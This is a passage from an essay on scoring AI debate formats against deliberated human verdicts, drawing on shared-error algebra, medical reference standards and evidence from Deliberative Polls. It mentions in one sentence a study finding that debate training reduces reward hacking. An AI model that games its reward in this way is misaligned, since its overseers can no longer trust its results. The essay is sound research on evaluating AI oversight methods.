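| Quick verdict wrong, benchmark right | 20 | 18 |
| **Quick verdict matches the ideal verdict** | **75** | **65** |
| **Quick verdict agrees with the benchmark** | **65** | **79** |

Format B scores 14 points higher than Format A against the benchmark, although its judges are actually ten points less accurate. They get credit for 17 questions that both they and the benchmark got wrong, while Format A's judges lose credit for 15 questions that they got right and the benchmark got wrong.

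The better format can lose with much less shared error than this. For two formats with accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂, the difference between their scores is (2*b* − 1)(*a*₁ − *a*₂) + 2(*c*₁ − *c*₂). If the benchmark is right 80% of the time, Format A's ten-point advantage in accuracy raises its agreement score by only six points. A covariance of just 0.03 for Format B cancels that lead, which for these accuracies is a correlation of about 0.16.

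The same expression shows that the accuracy claim and the ranking claim are independent. If neither format shares errors with the benchmark, the better format gets the higher expected score whenever the benchmark is right more than half the time. Format A would have an expected score of 55% and Format B 53% against a benchmark that was right only 60% of the time, less often than either format. The order would be correct, though researchers would need many questions to detect such a small gap. In the table's example, the benchmark is more accurate than both formats, but the order is wrong.

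*Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) derives an equivalent result for computer programs that sort data into categories. A program's accuracy minus its agreement with a reference equals the reference's error rate minus twice the rate at which both are wrong. Agreement therefore equals accuracy if the program is also wrong on half of the reference's mistakes. In the paper's example, a program and a reference each get two of four items right, and they are both wrong on one. They agree on two of the four, so agreement equals the program's accuracy even though the reference is very poor. Format A shares five of the benchmark's 20 mistakes, which is fewer than half, so its score is too low. Format B shares 17, which is more than half, so its score is too high.

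Shared error also changes what someone should conclude when a quick verdict and a deliberated one agree. When Format A and the benchmark agree, they are right 60 times out of 65 (92%), but when Format B and the benchmark agree, they are right 62 times out of 79 (78%). The second rate is slightly lower than the benchmark's overall accuracy, so it would be a mistake to treat Format B's agreement as confirmation.

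### Shared error in the assisted-dying case

Suppose Format B lets each debater tell one personal story, while Format A allows only claims that the judge can check against a cited source. The weekend group watches films about people's own experiences, as the English jury did. One of the films and one debater's story describe a terrible death in a hospice, and both leave people believing that such deaths are far more common than they are. Suppose also that these people would oppose legalisation on ideal reflection, with the true figure in mind. The weekend group and Format B's judges vote for legalisation, while Format A's judges, who saw the figure and no story, vote against it. Because the researchers use the weekend group's verdict as the standard, they mark Format A's judges wrong, even though those judges reached the same verdict as ideal reflection would.

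The two groups could make the same mistakes even without any stories. The organisers of the weekend and the AI debaters might rely on the same report, with the same mistaken estimate of how often doctors misjudge a prognosis. Both might leave out people who can't easily attend or be interviewed, such as those with advanced dementia. Matching the weekend group to the debate judges in background and opinion makes the comparison fairer in one way, but it also gives both groups the same prejudices. A rhetorical trick that persuades a judge in 20 minutes may also persuade a jury over a weekend.

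Some questions are also harder than others. Suppose that on half the questions the quick verdict and the benchmark are each right 95% of the time, and on the other half they are right 55% and 65% of the time, respectively. Even if their errors are unrelated within each half, the covariance over all the questions is 0.03. This can distort a ranking of two formats if one shares more errors with the benchmark than the other does. If difficulty affected both formats equally, it would raise both scores by the same amount. A format that resembles a small citizens' jury, with the same kinds of speakers and briefings, is likely to share more errors with a citizens' jury than an unfamiliar format is. If researchers try 20 formats and keep the one with the highest agreement, they will be selecting for shared error as well as accuracy.

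AI judges' errors can be strongly correlated, which researchers can measure when they have labels to check against. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) examined panels made up of repeated votes by the same AI model on a test set for AI judges. The correlation between the errors of different votes was 0.66 to 0.71 for one group of models and 0.94 to 0.97 for another. Errors were still correlated when panels mixed models from different families but gave them all the same prompt. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models were almost no help in catching an automated judge's confident errors. Their median answer matched the judge's wrong answer on 82 of 83 questions. Researchers chose these questions because the first judge had failed on them, so the figure doesn't apply to questions in general, and if every judge rejects a label, the label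 may be wrong. The correlation between quick and deliberated human verdicts could be much lower, since people aren't copies of a language model, but a correlation of 0.16 was enough to cancel Format A's advantage.

### How medicine manages without a gold standard

Doctors often have to evaluate a new test without a perfect one to compare it with. They call the comparison test the reference standard, and a gold standard only if it is never wrong. Depression is perhaps the closest medical case to a question of value. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* notes that clinicians assess it through questions and observation, that their assessments are highly subjective, and that no single test gives a perfect diagnosis.

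Even unrelated errors in the reference can distort the results badly. In a worked example in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, 100 of 1,000 cases are truly positive, a classifier detects 80% of them, and the reference is right 90% of the time. The classifier appears to detect only 50% when measured against this reference, because half of the cases that the reference labels positive are actually negative. Something similar could happen if the ideal verdict were rarely yes, so it would help if researchers reported how a format performs on each answer separately.

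Shared error can make a test look much better than it is. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* includes a constructed example with a new test that detects 80% of infections and a reference that detects half of them. If the two tests' results are unrelated among infected patients, the comparison gives the correct figure of 80%. If the correlation is 0.4, the new test appears to detect 96%, because it tends to find the same infections as the reference and the comparison can't properly measure how it does on the rest. Comparing the new test with a composite of two references gives 52.5% without the correlation and 53.2% with it. These estimates are close to each other but far below the true 80%. Combining several juries into one benchmark might likewise give a stable but wrong answer.

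*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviews 209 articles on what researchers do in this situation. If they know the reference's accuracy, *b*, they can correct for its errors algebraically. For the benchmark, this would mean subtracting 1 − *b* from the agreement score and dividing by 2*b* − 1. This correction changes Format A's score from 65% to 75%, which is its true accuracy. It changes Format B's score from 79% to 98%, although Format B's judges are right only 65% of the time. The correction works only when the judges' errors are unrelated to the reference's errors, a condition that *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* lists for three of the standard methods. It also requires knowing *b*, and nobody knows *b* for a question of value.

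The review's warning about discrepancy analysis carries over more directly. In this method, researchers send only the cases where the new test and the reference disagree to a further test. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that methodologists generally advise against it because it produces biased estimates. A team validating debate might make the same mistake by convening a second, longer jury only for the questions where the debate judges and the first jury disagreed. With Format B, the second jury would re-examine 21 questions but not the 17 that the debate judges and the first jury both got wrong.

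Researchers should also keep the test they are evaluating out of the reference, to avoid what the review calls incorporation bias. That would rule out letting people read an AI debate, deliberate about it for a weekend, and then grade the debate by their final votes. Doctors also try to do both tests close together, in case the patient's condition changes between them. Deliberation makes this hard, since a person's values may change over eight weeks, and her ideal verdict with them.

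Another approach, latent class analysis, treats the true diagnosis as unobserved and estimates the accuracy of all the tests together from the pattern of their results. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) proved that a related method works for classifiers under standard independence assumptions, but those assumptions are the problem here too. *MetaBayesDTA* calls independence typically unreasonable in clinical practice. In its example, a questionnaire on cognitive decline, a model that assumed independence fitted the data satisfactorily, but a model that dropped the assumption fitted better and gave lower estimates of the questionnaire's accuracy. The researchers had to add a stronger assumption elsewhere before the data could support the second model. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues cite studies in which models with different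 assumptions about shared error all fitted well but gave different answers. Debate researchers therefore couldn't use a good fit to work out how much error their formats shared with a jury.

The most useful idea from medicine may be to separate three properties of a reference: whether it is independent of the test, whether it is accurate, and whether it measures the disease at all. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* applies these distinctions to AI systems that look for a dental disease in X-rays, which researchers often evaluate against experts' markings on the same X-rays. Those markings are a good reference for a system meant to find what experts see in an X-ray, but a poor one when researchers report agreement with them as detection of the disease. Similarly, a weekend jury is a good reference for what people conclude after a weekend, but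 a doubtful one for what they would conclude after ideal reflection.

Dentists can sometimes go further and examine tissue, which is how researchers know that one kind of three-dimensional scan detects about 90% of cases. No comparable check exists for Ruth's ideal verdict, and this is the most important difference between medicine and debate. The modest rule in *Addressing the need for economic modelling* still applies. Researchers should state clearly when their reference is imperfect and what they have done about it.

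### The claim that a study of AI debate needs

A validation study that compares ways of running AI debate needs the ranking claim to hold for the formats it compares. Most validation studies of debate make such comparisons. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement on an unfamiliar scientific or technological subject, before and after reading an exchange written by AI. When two systems argued for opposing statements, the share of correct answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single system argued for one statement, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) similarly tests whether a weak judge grades a stronger system's answers better with a debate than with a single advocate or with the answer alone.

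Both studies use questions with known answers, and so does *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), despite its title. It uses 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had already checked against scientific articles, and one criterion for selecting them was that reliable sources could verify them. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) used subjective questions, but it measured how persuasive the debaters were, not how often the judges were right.

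If researchers had only a deliberated benchmark, neither the evidence claim nor the accuracy claim would be enough for such a comparison. Both claims are true of the benchmark in the table, and it still puts the formats in the wrong order. The replacement claim would make every benchmark correct by definition, but then two juries that reached opposite verdicts would both be correct, and researchers would have to say which of them a debate was supposed to match. The ranking claim is too weak if researchers want to report how often debate is right, not just which format is better, because they would also need to know the benchmark's accuracy and its shared error with each format.

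Researchers could test the ranking claim on questions with known answers. They could give questions like those of Carro and colleagues to deliberating groups, score each format against the groups' verdicts, and check whether the order matches the one from the true answers. The final scores of 57.6% and 48.8% differ by only about nine points, and with a benchmark that was right 80% of the time, a difference in covariance of less than 0.03 would be enough to hide that gap. The experiment would still measure the shared error, which so far is only a guess.

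A good result on factual questions would not show that the same holds for questions of value. Medical researchers have found that evaluating a test only on patients with a confirmed diagnosis can give biased results, because those patients may differ from the rest. Questions that come with an answer key may likewise differ from questions about assisted dying. Groups that share few errors about supersonic aircraft might share many about whether a frightened patient can choose freely. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of AI systems trained through debate, similarly warns that tasks involving value judgments may behave differently from those it tested.

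Researchers can avoid the ranking claim by claiming only that one format is better than another at predicting what people like the judges would conclude after a weekend of deliberation. For that purpose the benchmark is the target itself, so shared error does no harm. Governments and companies might well find such a prediction useful, since a debate costs far less than a weekend for 200 people. Whether they should want it depends partly on how a weekend of deliberation affects people's opinions.

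## What real deliberations do to opinions

Some researchers who study Deliberative Polls hold that deliberation brings people closer to the ideal verdict. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues call this verdict a person's full-consideration attitude, the one she would hold with unlimited information and reflection. They place attitudes on a scale from 0 (completely against a policy) to 1 (completely for it), so someone can get closer to her ideal verdict without changing sides. If Ruth is at 0.3 on legalising assisted dying and would be at 0.7 after full consideration, a weekend of deliberation that moves her to 0.45 has brought her closer, although she still opposes legalisation.

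Luskin and colleagues admit that we never know anyone's full-consideration attitude, and they say that for their purposes it only has to exist. They also take it as an axiom that this attitude best fits the person's values and interests. Anyone who shares Rosati's or Carlsmith's doubts will hesitate to accept either assumption. The researchers could, however, measure whether deliberation changed opinions in three ways that critics regard as distortions.

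### Three suspected distortions

Luskin and colleagues think a discussion can change opinions in two ways. People may consider the arguments and evidence seriously and with an open mind. They may also respond to social dynamics. Most people like approval and avoid open disagreement, and some are less fluent, less assertive or less listened to than others, often because they are socially disadvantaged. If social dynamics caused most of the opinion change, small groups should usually show three changes.

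| Change | What happens in the group | How the researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | Members' opinions become more alike | The standard deviation of their opinions before, minus the standard deviation after |
| Polarization | The average moves toward whichever end of the scale it was already nearer | The change in the average, positive if it is toward that end |
| Domination | The average moves toward the opinions that socially advantaged members started with | The change in the average, positive if it is in their direction |

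Suppose two men and two women discuss assisted dying. The men start at 0.8 and 1.0 and the women at 0.4 and 0.6, so the group's average is 0.7. The men finish at 0.8 and 0.9 and the women at 0.7 and 0.8, so the group's average is now 0.8. The standard deviation falls from 0.22 to 0.07, so homogenization is 0.15. The average rises by 0.1, toward both the nearer end of the scale and the men's starting average of 0.9, so polarization and domination are both 0.1. All three measures can be negative. Polarization, for example, is negative when a group's average moves toward the middle.

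The data came from 21 Deliberative Polls, 16 of them face to face and five online. Eleven took place in the United States, five in Britain, two across the European Union, and one each in China, Australia and Bulgaria. The 5,736 participants discussed 139 issues in 372 small groups. Luskin and colleagues treated each group's opinions on each issue as one case, giving 2,601 cases. They counted participants as advantaged if they were male, had above-median education, had above-median income, or met all three conditions.

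They found very little homogenization, polarization or domination. Opinions became more alike in 59.5% of cases, but the average homogenization was only 0.013. In a group of 20 people spread across the scale, two members can produce slightly more than that by each moving 0.1 toward the middle. Groups moved toward the nearer extreme in 45.4% of cases, slightly less often than they moved toward the middle, and the average change was 0.022 toward the middle. Domination occurred in 45% to 48% of cases, depending on the kind of advantage. Advantaged and disadvantaged members drew closer together, and when gender, education and income were taken separately, the advantaged moved slightly further than the disadvantaged.

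These figures are meaningful only because participants changed their opinions. The average participant moved by about 0.2 on the scale, most of a step on a five-point questionnaire, and the average opinion of a whole sample moved by about 0.09.

Siu (2017), in *Deliberation & the Challenge of Inequality*, reached a similar conclusion about privilege from five American Deliberative Polls with 1,474 participants in 99 small groups. About half of the groups moved toward the opinions of their more privileged members, which is about what chance would produce. The share was highest for movement toward the opinions of college graduates, averaging 54% but reaching 71% in one poll. Siu also found no significant difference between men and women in how long they spoke, and no sign that people who spoke more had more influence. In studies of juries, by contrast, men and better-educated jurors talk more.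 But four of Siu's five polls took place online, by voice alone, with software that queued speakers and let moderators mute them, controls that few juries have.

### Why an undistorted group may still be wrong

These results are good evidence that the format doesn't routinely push people toward agreement, extremes or the views of well-off men. They are much weaker evidence that participants got closer to their full-consideration attitudes, because none of the three measures includes those attitudes.

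A deliberative event can score perfectly on homogenization, polarization and domination while moving every participant further from the view they would hold after full consideration. Suppose ten groups discuss assisted dying, and every participant would be at 0.9 after full consideration. Everyone starts between 0.1 and 0.9, with an average of 0.6 in five groups and 0.4 in the other five. A mistake in the briefing makes the law look more dangerous than it is, and everyone moves down by 0.1. The spread of opinion within each group hasn't changed, so homogenization is zero. Five groups have moved toward the middle and five toward the nearer extreme, so polarization averages zero. Domination can also average zero if the men started above their group's average in five groups and below it in the other five.

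A discussion can also produce all three supposed distortions while moving people closer to the opinions they would hold after full consideration. In the earlier example, the two women may have moved because the men told them something true about hospices. If all four people would settle at 0.8, the discussion brought three of them closer to it and left the fourth, who was already there, unchanged.

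Luskin and colleagues connect their measures to full consideration by arguing that the outside world distorts people's opinions before they deliberate. Like-minded friends and one-sided media pull opinions toward the extremes, while ignorance and inattention keep them near the middle. Weighing the merits should partly undo both effects. If the two are about equally strong, deliberation should produce polarization in roughly half of cases and moderation in the rest, which is close to what they observed. But they call equal strength only "the safest guess", and other processes would give the same result. If people changed their minds more or less at random, the average would also move toward the nearer extreme about half the time.

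O'Flynn and Sood point out in *What Would Dahl Say?* that organisers usually conduct the first survey by telephone with people who have little reason to concentrate, whereas participants fill in the second one themselves after a weekend of hard work. (Sood worked on both studies.) The first answers therefore probably contain more random error. Random error spreads answers out, so some of the tiny homogenization effect may reflect more careful answers to the second survey rather than opinions becoming more alike.

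Fishkin, who devised the Deliberative Poll, is one of Luskin's co-authors, and Siu was deputy director of Fishkin's centre at Stanford when she published her essay. These ties are no reason to dismiss the results, and Luskin and colleagues have published their data, but it would be good if someone with less of a stake in the format repeated the work.

### Group polarization

Two decades earlier, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein had described a much less reassuring pattern. *Deliberative Trouble?* (Sunstein, 2000) says that group polarization occurs when members of a deliberating group move toward a more extreme point in the direction they already leaned. He regards this as a statistical regularity, and a shorter essay, *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy* (Sunstein, 2002), gives examples from research in over a dozen countries. After talking among themselves, moderately pro-feminist American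 women became more strongly pro-feminist, and a group of French citizens became more critical of the United States and its intentions in giving economic aid.

Sunstein offers three explanations. If most members of a group lean towards legalising assisted dying, most of the arguments they hear will be for it, and people who hear mostly one side tend to move towards it. Members also care how they compare with the rest. A man who thinks of himself as unusually sympathetic to dying patients may find that everyone else in the group is at least as sympathetic, and move further towards legalisation to keep his relative position. Finally, agreement makes people more confident, and confident people tend to take more extreme positions.

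Deliberative Polls don't show this pattern consistently, as Sunstein acknowledged. In a British poll on crime, the share of participants who thought sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to prevent crime fell from 57% to 38%. In another poll, support for making divorce harder rose from 36% to 57%, so a minority view became the majority one. Some majorities did grow, such as the one for more legal pressure on fathers to pay child support, which rose from 70% to 85%.

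He suggests four reasons for the difference. The participants didn't have to reach a decision together, moderators kept the discussion open, the groups were very diverse, and the written materials gave detailed arguments for both sides. Luskin and colleagues similarly credit the absence of a group decision and the random mixing of participants, and add that Deliberative Polls firmly discourage shows of hands along the way.

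It is hard to tell which of these features matters most. People in some experiments polarized even when nobody asked them for a group decision. Diversity doesn't always prevent polarization, since jurors are fairly diverse and still shift. Sunstein, David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman studied how juries set punitive damages, the extra money a court orders a defendant to pay as punishment. In 27% of cases, the jury's award was at least as high as the highest figure any of its members had favoured before they talked. Sunstein's explanation is that people arguing for a higher award have an automatic rhetorical advantage over those arguing for a lower one. If one side had a similar advantage on assisted dying, debates and juries would share another source of error.

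Sunstein expects balanced materials to turn large majorities into small ones, since each side gets a full set of arguments however few people held its view at the start. That is welcome if the question is close. But if the law would let relatives order the drugs without asking the patient, a briefing that gave three pages to each side might persuade a few participants that the case for the law is stronger than it is. So the slight movement toward the middle that Luskin and colleagues found could be a correction of people's earlier extremism or a product of the briefing's format.

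Movement toward an extreme is not always a bad sign. The English jury on assisted dying started with a majority for legalisation and ended with a larger and stronger one, which looks like group polarization. But the same shift would have happened if the evidence for changing the law was strong and the jurors understood it. Sunstein himself writes that nobody can say whether polarization is good or bad without knowing the substance of the issue.

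### Learning, private thought and discussion

If the problem with deliberation is that people influence one another, it matters how much of the change in their opinions comes from discussion. Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, followed a citizens' jury on an Australian environmental issue and compared its two phases. The jurors' attitudes changed more in the information phase, when they were largely taking in evidence and thinking about it for themselves, than in the later formal discussion. The jurors' own accounts of what had influenced them most were consistent with this.

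Learning in Deliberative Polls seems to follow a similar timetable. Participants learn a fair number of relevant facts, and O'Flynn and Sood report that they acquire roughly two-thirds of the kind of information found in the briefing materials before the small groups meet. The gains are uneven. Some participants don't finish the briefing, and among people who start out badly informed, those with more education learn more. People also tend to absorb facts that suit their existing opinions. Small-group discussion mostly corrects this bias, so it may do more to balance what people know than to add to it.

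Other evidence suggests that information does little by itself. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) cites Deliberative Polls in which the organisers separated the parts of the process. People who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. *Talking it out with others vs. deliberation within* (Landemore and Mercier) also defends discussion, and argues that reasoning usually improves people's views when they do it with others rather than alone.

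These findings conflict less than they seem to. An Australian juror in the information phase knew that she would soon have to discuss the evidence with the others, so she had a good reason to think hard about it. Someone who gets a booklet and a second questionnaire has no such reason. The information phase also came first, so it could change minds before the discussion began. If the jurors had talked before they heard the evidence, the discussion might have seemed more important. Settling this would take an experiment that varied the order, which a single jury can't provide.

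If reading and private thought cause most of the change in opinion, researchers could build a benchmark more cheaply by asking people to spend a day alone with good materials instead of paying for a weekend in a hotel. But a person reading alone would lose whatever correction the small groups provide. Her verdict would probably also share more errors with the verdict of an AI debate's judge, who reads alone too.

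What participants learn depends partly on luck, because those assigned to a better-informed or more varied small group learn more. O'Flynn and Sood point out that if a group's membership affects its members' opinions, assigning the same sample of people to different tables would produce a different result. They recommend either making the groups more alike or estimating how the result would vary across all possible assignments. They also think participants probably pick up false information from one another, because nobody checks what people say at the tables.

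Goodin and Niemeyer's approach suggests a way to tell when people have deliberated long enough. Organisers could survey participants several times, as O'Flynn and Sood propose, in the hope that opinions will change more slowly as people approach their fully informed preferences. The weakness, which O'Flynn and Sood note, is that opinions also settle after one-sided persuasion. Someone who repeatedly hears only the case against assisted dying will eventually stop changing her mind.

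### America in One Room

A different test is whether opinions stay changed after participants go home. The most detailed evidence comes from America in One Room, a Deliberative Poll held in Dallas from 19 to 22 September 2019. Just over 520 registered voters from around the United States discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They spent the weekend in groups of about 13, alternating between group discussions and sessions with experts, each 90 minutes long. They rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the event. A control group of 844 people answered essentially the same questions but didn't attend.

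Before deliberating, Republicans and Democrats were extremely polarized on 26 of the proposals. This meant that at least 15% of Republicans were at one end of the scale and at least 15% of Democrats were at the other, and that most members of each party who took a position were on the same side as their party's extreme. After deliberating, the parties' average ratings were significantly closer on 20 of the 26. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* that some of the changes were as large as 40 percentage points, among Republicans on the toughest immigration proposals and among Democrats on the most ambitious redistribution plans. The control group hardly changed.

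The organisers asked the same questions again in July 2020. The table gives participants' average scores on the 26 polarized proposals, where 0 is the most liberal position and 10 the most conservative.

| Issue | Before the weekend | End of the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
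| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| All five | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

The weekend moved participants to the left on four issues and to the right on the economy, so it didn't simply favour one party. Ten months later, about 70% of the shift on immigration had disappeared, as had more than 80% of the shifts on the economy and foreign policy. Almost all of the small shift on health care remained. But when Fishkin and colleagues compared the participants with the control group over those ten months, the long-term effects on opinion appeared to disappear.

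A year after the event, participants did still differ significantly from the control group, both in how they intended to vote and in how they actually voted. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to greater political engagement, which they think the weekend prompted. That would be important to anyone who wants better citizens, but it doesn't show that participants' opinions at the end of the weekend were closer to those they would reach through ideal reflection.

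They argue that the return to old opinions doesn't matter much if the purpose is to consult the public. A Deliberative Poll aims to find out what people think when the issues are fresh and they have engaged with the competing arguments. Afterwards participants forget, go back to their usual friends and news sources, and hear one side again. On this account, their considered opinions are the ones they held on Sunday, before a loud and nasty election campaign eroded them by July.

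This is plausible, but the same figures would appear if the other participants' company had influenced people's opinions only temporarily. After four days with the same dozen people, a participant may have softened her opinions, perhaps rightly, because she had come to like someone who disagreed with her, and hardened them again once she was home. We can't tell from the average scores which happened. It would help to know whether the participants who still remembered the facts and arguments in July had also kept their new opinions. If they had, forgetting would be the better explanation.

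Researchers who want a benchmark for AI debate would have to choose between the answers participants gave on Sunday and those they gave in July, ten months later. On immigration, the average participant moved by more than a point and then most of the way back, so which of two debate formats ranks higher could depend on which answers the researchers use. The July answers aren't necessarily more reflective, since most people presumably spent very little of those ten months thinking about immigration policy.

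### Whose considered opinion it is

Even a lasting change of opinion would be limited to the people who took part. O'Flynn and Sood estimate that roughly three-quarters of people invited to a Deliberative Poll don't come. Attendance was nearly 92% of those invited at one event in China, about 12% in Greece and 4.1% in Argentina. Those who come typically know more about politics than those who stay away. Only about 2% of invitations to the English jury brought a reply. When organisers choose among the people who reply, they can correct for age, income and opinion, but not for willingness to spend eight weeks discussing death.

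In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues against letting mini-publics make decisions for everyone else. Her objection would apply even if everyone invited took part. The members of a mini-public may resemble the population when they arrive, but by the time they vote, they have heard evidence and arguments that the rest of the population hasn't, and many have changed their minds. Organisers value the verdict for this reason, but it no longer reflects what the public thinks. People who stayed at home still hold their old opinions for their old reasons, so asking them to treat the mini-public's conclusion as their own considered view means asking them to defer to strangers.

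A defender might reply that the members of a mini-public are like the citizens outside it, so their conclusion shows what anyone would think after the same process. Lafont answers that mini-publics seldom agree. Even the English jury split 20 to seven, with one member undecided. Ruth can't assume that she would have joined the 20, because she may have more in common with the seven. She can't tell which side shares her values unless she follows the arguments herself.

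This is a strong objection to giving a mini-public authority over people who weren't there, but it is less damaging to the claim that the verdict is evidence. Fishkin and colleagues treat the considered judgment of a Deliberative Poll as a recommendation, and Ruth can learn from a recommendation without being bound by it. If most of the jurors wanted a law that she opposes, she has some reason to wonder what they heard.

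How much Ruth should learn from a deliberation depends on details that organisers often don't report. Suppose 100 people deliberate, of whom 60 start in favour of legalisation and 40 start against. At the end, 55 of the 60 are still in favour and 15 of the 40 have switched to supporting it, so the vote is 70 to 30. This is evidence that most of the public would support legalisation after such a process. But Ruth started against it, and only 37.5% of the people who did so ended up in favour, which suggests that she would probably still oppose it. She can't learn this from the English jury, because nobody tracked individual shifts, and only five of its final voters began as opponents anyway.

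Lafont's objection therefore holds in a narrower form. A mini-public can provide good evidence about a population but fairly poor evidence about any one member of it. It can also do very little to give Ruth the reasons for the view, which she would need in order to endorse it reflectively.

### The same judges or matched groups

Researchers who score AI debates have to choose whose deliberation to use. They could ask the judges of the debates to deliberate afterwards, or recruit other people who resemble the judges.

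Using the same judges seems to avoid Lafont's problem. If Ruth reads a debate on Friday, gives her verdict, and then deliberates over the weekend, the researchers can compare her verdicts before and after deliberation. They can also see whether debate works better for people who start out opposed. But the first verdict may influence the second. If Ruth told the researchers on Friday that the law should stay as it is, she may want to be consistent. She may also spend the weekend defending the best argument she read from the debater. If that argument was misleading, both verdicts will contain the same mistake.

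Researchers who ask the same person to deliberate twice could leave a long gap so that she forgets the first debate. But participants in America in One Room changed their average opinions considerably in ten months without deliberating again, so her opinion could change during the gap for reasons unrelated to either deliberation. Memory is a milder problem in Deliberative Polls, where participants answer the questionnaire before they deliberate and may remember their answers. A control group that answers twice shows how much answers change without deliberation, but not whether giving an earlier answer makes someone harder to persuade at the event.

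Using separate groups prevents a person's first verdict from affecting her second. The simplest way to make the groups comparable is to recruit everyone together and divide them at random, which tends to balance even unmeasured traits. However, the researchers never see both verdicts from one person, so they can compare only averages.

Overall levels of support don't show how many people deliberation moves. In the English research, 69% of people in the online survey and 71% of the jurors supported legalisation. Even if the two groups had been perfectly matched, those figures would be consistent with nearly everyone keeping the same answer and a net 2% coming to support legalisation. At the other extreme, they would also be consistent with 60% of people changing their answer, if all 31% who didn't support it at first came to support it and 29% turned against it.

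How researchers score the judges also matters. Suppose that, on ideal reflection, 70 of every 100 judges would support a law and 30 would oppose it, and that a matched group deliberates and votes 70 to 30. If the researchers treat the majority's answer as correct for everyone, a debate format that led every judge to her own ideal verdict would score only 70%, while one that led all 100 to support the law would score 100%. Comparing the proportions would be fairer, because the first format would match the group exactly and the second would be off by 30 points. But a third format could also match the group exactly while leading 60 of the 100 judges to the wrong verdict, if it won over all 30 who should have opposed the law and lost 30 who should have supported it.

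A study could combine the two designs by randomly assigning half of the recruits to judge a debate and then deliberate, and the other half only to deliberate. Each person in the first group would give two verdicts, which could be compared, and the second group would provide a benchmark unaffected by the debate. Any difference between the groups' final votes would be an estimate of how far judging the debate had shifted the later verdict on average. If the groups voted alike, the paired verdicts would be somewhat easier to trust, although the debate could still have pushed some judges one way and an equal number the other.

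## Whether better conditions bring a better verdict

Paired verdicts and matched groups can show how a weekend of deliberation changes people's answers, but not whether the new answers are better. People who trust the new answers usually do so because of the conditions in which participants reached them. Their argument is roughly as follows.

1. A person's ideal verdict is the one she would give with full information, unlimited time and no errors of reasoning.
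2. A weekend of deliberation meets these conditions more fully than 20 minutes with a transcript.
3. So her verdict after the weekend is nearer to her ideal verdict than her quick one.

Better conditions don't necessarily bring a better verdict. Entering three digits of a four-digit door code correctly leaves the door as firmly shut as entering none. The argument needs the further premise that each improvement in the conditions moves the verdict in the right direction, or at least that all the improvements together do.

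Wiens (2014), in *Against Ideal Guidance*, discusses a similar gap in arguments about justice. The economist Amartya Sen had pointed out that we can tell that Mount McKinley is higher than Kilimanjaro without knowing that Everest is the highest mountain. One reply is that someone who wants to reach the highest peak needs to know which one it is. A climber on top of McKinley is higher than a climber at Everest's base camp, but much further from the summit of Everest.

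Sen also noted that there are many ways to measure how far something falls short of an ideal, which makes even the claim that deliberation improves conditions less secure than it looks. By Sunday afternoon Ruth has more information than she had on Friday, and there is fairly good evidence that deliberation informs people. But she is also tired, and a dozen people she has come to like are watching her decide. If calm and independence are among the ideal conditions, the weekend's conditions may be better in some respects and worse in others. Suppose, though, that they are better in some respects and worse in none.

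### Two mistakes that cancel out

In a hypothetical population, 50% would support a law on assisted dying after ideal reflection, but two mistakes distort people's quick verdicts. Films have led many people to think that terrible deaths in hospices are far more common than they are, which adds 15 points to support. Many also think the law would let doctors act without the patient's consent, which subtracts 12 points. Quick support is therefore 53%.

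A group from this population then deliberates for a weekend. The briefing includes the clause on consent and a lawyer answers questions about it, so the participants drop their mistake about consent. Nobody corrects their mistake about hospices. Support rises to 65%, five times as far from the ideal figure as before, although the participants have lost a false belief and gained no new one.

| What the weekend corrects | Support | Distance from the ideal |
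|---|---|---|
| Neither mistake | 53% | 3 points |
| The mistake about consent | 65% | 15 points |
| The mistake about hospices | 38% | 12 points |
| Half of each mistake | 51.5% | 1.5 points |
| Both mistakes | 50% | 0 points |

When two mistakes push in opposite directions, the error is the difference between them. Correcting only one leaves an error as large as the other, so it reduces the error only if the corrected mistake was more than twice as large as the one that remains. Here, neither mistake is more than twice as large as the other. A weekend that fully corrected the mistake about consent would also have to remove at least 12 of the 15 points due to the films to do no worse than the quick verdict.

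The same thing can happen to a single person. A man who would oppose the law on ideal reflection might hold both false beliefs on Friday and still oppose it, because they roughly cancel out. By Sunday he has learned that the law requires consent, but he still overestimates the number of terrible deaths, so he votes for it. He has moved from the right verdict, which he held by luck, to the wrong one, even though he now understands the law better.

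With more time than a weekend, someone might have corrected the mistake about hospices too. That is a reason to trust the end of the process, but the benchmark comes from somewhere in the middle.

### The theory of the second best

Economists have known about this kind of problem since 1956, when Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published their general theory of the second best. On the standard account, an economy is as efficient as it can be when a set of conditions holds, such as prices that match the cost of producing one more unit. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that if one of these conditions cannot be met, it is in general no longer desirable to meet the rest.

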